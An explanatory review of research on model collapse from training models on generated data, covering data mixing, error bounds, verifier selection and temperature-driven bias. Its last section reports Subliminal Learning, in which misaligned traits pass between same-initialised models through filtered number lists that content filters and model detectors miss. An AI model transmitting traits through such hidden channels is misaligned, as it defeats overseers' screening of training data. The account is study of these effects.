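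In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that generated data is usually added to real data, as on the web, instead of replacing it. They trained chains of small language models on 470 million tokens of children's stories, which served as the real data although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. In each round they trained a new model from scratch and used it to generate a dataset as large as the original, which they either added to the earlier data or used in its place.

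The table shows the error on original stories for a model with nine million weights. An error of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and 2.91 to about 18.

| How the models generated text | First model | Fourth, adding | Fourth, replacing | Tenth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Sampling that favors probable words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

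By the fourth round, the models trained on both old and new data had four times as much text. When the researchers replaced the old data but generated four times as much text, the error still rose to 2.18, so the amount of text does not explain the result.

The drop from 1.82 to 1.74 may be due only to the extra training steps that come with more text, rather than to anything new in the generated stories. In a test with a fifth of the stories, the first model's error was 2.56 after one pass. Adding three generated datasets reduced it to 2.28, while three passes over the original stories reduced it to 1.99.

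Keeping the real data also worked less well for images. In a chain of models that generated faces, the error still rose slowly, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated pictures.

### Why adding data limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error for linear regression, where each model labels the data for the next. With T examples per round, d inputs and noise of variance σ², the expected error after n rounds is

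σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n when new data replaces old

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when it joins the old

After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times that of the first model if each round's data replace the earlier data, and 1.63 times if all the data are kept. When all the data are kept, those from round i make up 1/i of the training set when they arrive, so their noise moves the model only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends this result to a broad class of statistical models.

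The bell curve benefits in the same way. If each round adds 100 samples to the old ones, round i multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100i²), so the expected variance never falls below 98.4% of the original.

This depends on how fast the generated data grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to an earlier study of image models that did find a collapse. In that study, each round added twice as much generated data as all the data so far, so the newest data always made up two thirds of the training set and its influence did not shrink.

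### How much real data is enough

Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions in the literature. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

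A more pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied one round of training on n examples, a share p of which have labels from a flawed model. For linear regression with plenty of data, the error is about

σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² measures how far the flawed model's labels differ from the true ones. More data reduces the first term but not the second. They conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%.

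However, the remaining error can be very small. If σ² and c² are both 1, it is 0.01 with 10% synthetic data and 0.0001 with 1%. With 1% synthetic data, the remaining error equals the ordinary error only when there are 10,000 examples for every input.

The result of Dohmatob and colleagues is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because it assumes a bias, whereas each model in Gerstgrasser's regression chains adds random error.

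The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and generated stories. Even moderate amounts of good generated text slowed improvement. They predicted that the error would eventually level off, but did not confirm this.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, show that adding generated data can avoid collapse even as the real share approaches zero. In their setting, every round adds n samples, so after T rounds only 1/T of the data is real. If the models satisfy certain smoothness conditions and n is large enough, the error stays on the order of 1/√n regardless of T. The required n grows only slowly with T.

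Without those conditions, adding data may not help at all. Barzilai and Shamir construct a case in which the first model is excellent and half of the second model's data is real, but the second model still has a substantial chance of failing. They designed this case for the proof and think neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, ask how much fresh human data each training round needs to guarantee stability. An earlier analysis compared models by the ordinary geometric distance between their lists of output probabilities, which is misleading when the lists are long. With 10,000 possible outputs, two models that each spread their probability evenly over a different half are only 0.02 apart by that measure, even though they have no outputs in common.

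With a better measure, the ratio of human to generated data in the example grows slightly faster than the 2.5th power of the number of outputs. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is more than 500 billion human examples for each generated one, ignoring constant factors. This amount is sufficient but may be far more than necessary, so the theorem gives little practical guidance.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline as long as generated data is added to real data, but they do expect models to lose some rare cases. Average error can hide this loss, because it may still improve if a model becomes useless for one case in a thousand and slightly better for the rest.

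### Selecting which samples to keep

Developers can also filter generated data before training on it. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then right. If the next model reproduces that share and the process repeats, the figure rises to 93% and then 98%. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by

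share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted

which is 3 in this example. As with the noisy checks on fixed task sets, selection helps whenever this ratio is above 1.

If the selector shares the generator's errors, the same process works in reverse. Suppose the selector accepts a popular wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer only 60% of the time. The share of right answers falls from 60% to 50% after one round, 40% after two and 2.5% after ten. Without any selection, the share would only drift at random. Shared errors are probably also why the disagreement filters failed on the humanoid task.

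A selector can do damage even if every sample it keeps is good. Suppose it keeps the half of the bell curve's samples that are most probable under the generator, which are those closest to the mean. The variance then falls to 14% of its original value in a single round. Without the selector, the expected variance would take about 194 rounds to fall that far. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also cites recent evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse.

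One way to avoid shared errors is to select generated data by its measured effect on the outside world. In *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026), a language model with seven billion weights wrote programs to free storage space on simulated computers. The next version trained only on attempts that had freed space.

In one chain, the space gained per run rose from 5.2 gigabytes with the original model to 18.1 with the second version and 25.6 with the thirteenth. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and results for the versions in between varied too much to show steady progress. Each round used 4,500 examples from the model and 500 from an older collection of questions and answers, which may have helped keep the chain stable.

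Even a perfect verifier can only choose among the samples it receives, so it cannot restore a rare case that the generator no longer produces. Outside checks are also harder to apply to text from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that methods against collapse usually assume that developers control the loop, know which model produced the data or have correct labels.

### Majority patterns that grow

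Generated text can also exaggerate whatever is already common. Suppose 80% of the surgeons in a collection of stories are men. A model that samples in exact proportion would keep this share on average. But developers often lower the temperature, which makes probable words even more probable. At temperature τ, the odds between two options become

(original odds)^(1/τ)

With τ = 0.5, a ratio of 4 men to 1 woman among the surgeons becomes 16 to 1, so the share of women falls from 20% to 6%. The table shows this share in the training data of successive models, assuming each model otherwise copies its data perfectly.

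| Model | New stories replace old ones | New stories join old ones |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Third | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Tenth | practically 0% | 3.1% |

Adding data stopped the bell curve from shrinking much, but here it only slows the decline, because the low temperature favors the majority in every round.

Fresh real stories in every round can stop the decline without removing the bias. In the equation that Marchi and colleagues use, the share eventually settles where

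share in the data = (share in generated stories + μ × share in real stories) / (1 + μ)

and μ is the number of real stories for each generated one. The share of women settles at about 4% with one real story for every four generated ones, at 11% with equal numbers, and at 17% with four real stories for each generated one.

The temperature also explains the much larger errors that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found when new stories replaced old ones and models favored probable words because they sampled at 0.3 instead of 1.

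### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If generated data includes too few women among its surgeons, a reader can find the bias by counting. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

Researchers instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except plain lists in the correct format, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

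Harmful traits spread in the same way. One generator was trained on insecure computer code and became *misaligned*, meaning that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. It also generated lists of numbers, from which the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A learner trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to about 10% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for learners trained on lists from ordinary models.

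The main condition is that the generator and the learner start from the same or very similar weights. The owl preference generally did not pass between different model families, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5.

The same condition held in a test with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The generator had three extra outputs with no role in recognizing digits. After training only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, a learner could recognize more than half of real digits. This did not work when the learner and the generator started from different weights.

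A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its preference for owls equals the second weight, and its output for numbers equals the sum of both weights. Both weights start at 0. Training on owls raises the generator's second weight to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The learner also starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to match the generator's number output. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the learner acquires half of the generator's preference for owls.

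In a differently initialized network, the number output might instead depend on the first weight minus the second. Matching the same output would then lower the second weight to −0.5, giving the learner a negative preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if the generator is one small training step from the shared starting point, a small imitation step on any data cannot move the learner away from the generator. To a first approximation, if the generator's weights changed by u and its outputs on the training data by Ju, imitation changes the learner's weights by ηJᵀJu, where η is the step size. The inner product of the two weight changes is η‖Ju‖², which is never negative. The theorem does not predict how strong the trait will be after long training.

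A content filter can remove mentions of owls, suspicious numbers or answers a verifier marks wrong, but not a pattern spread across thousands of ordinary-looking lists if no single list reveals it. When Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the traits in the data, the models did not do so reliably. Changing the learner's starting weights works better against this kind of transfer, but a learner from another model family would still copy the share of women among the surgeons.

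In many systems where one network trains another, including R-Zero and SOAR, the generator and the learner start as copies of the same model, which is the main condition for traits to spread between them. However, the learners in R-Zero and SOAR train on rewards instead of imitating the generator's text, and the experiments by Cloud and colleagues do not show whether traits can also spread that way.
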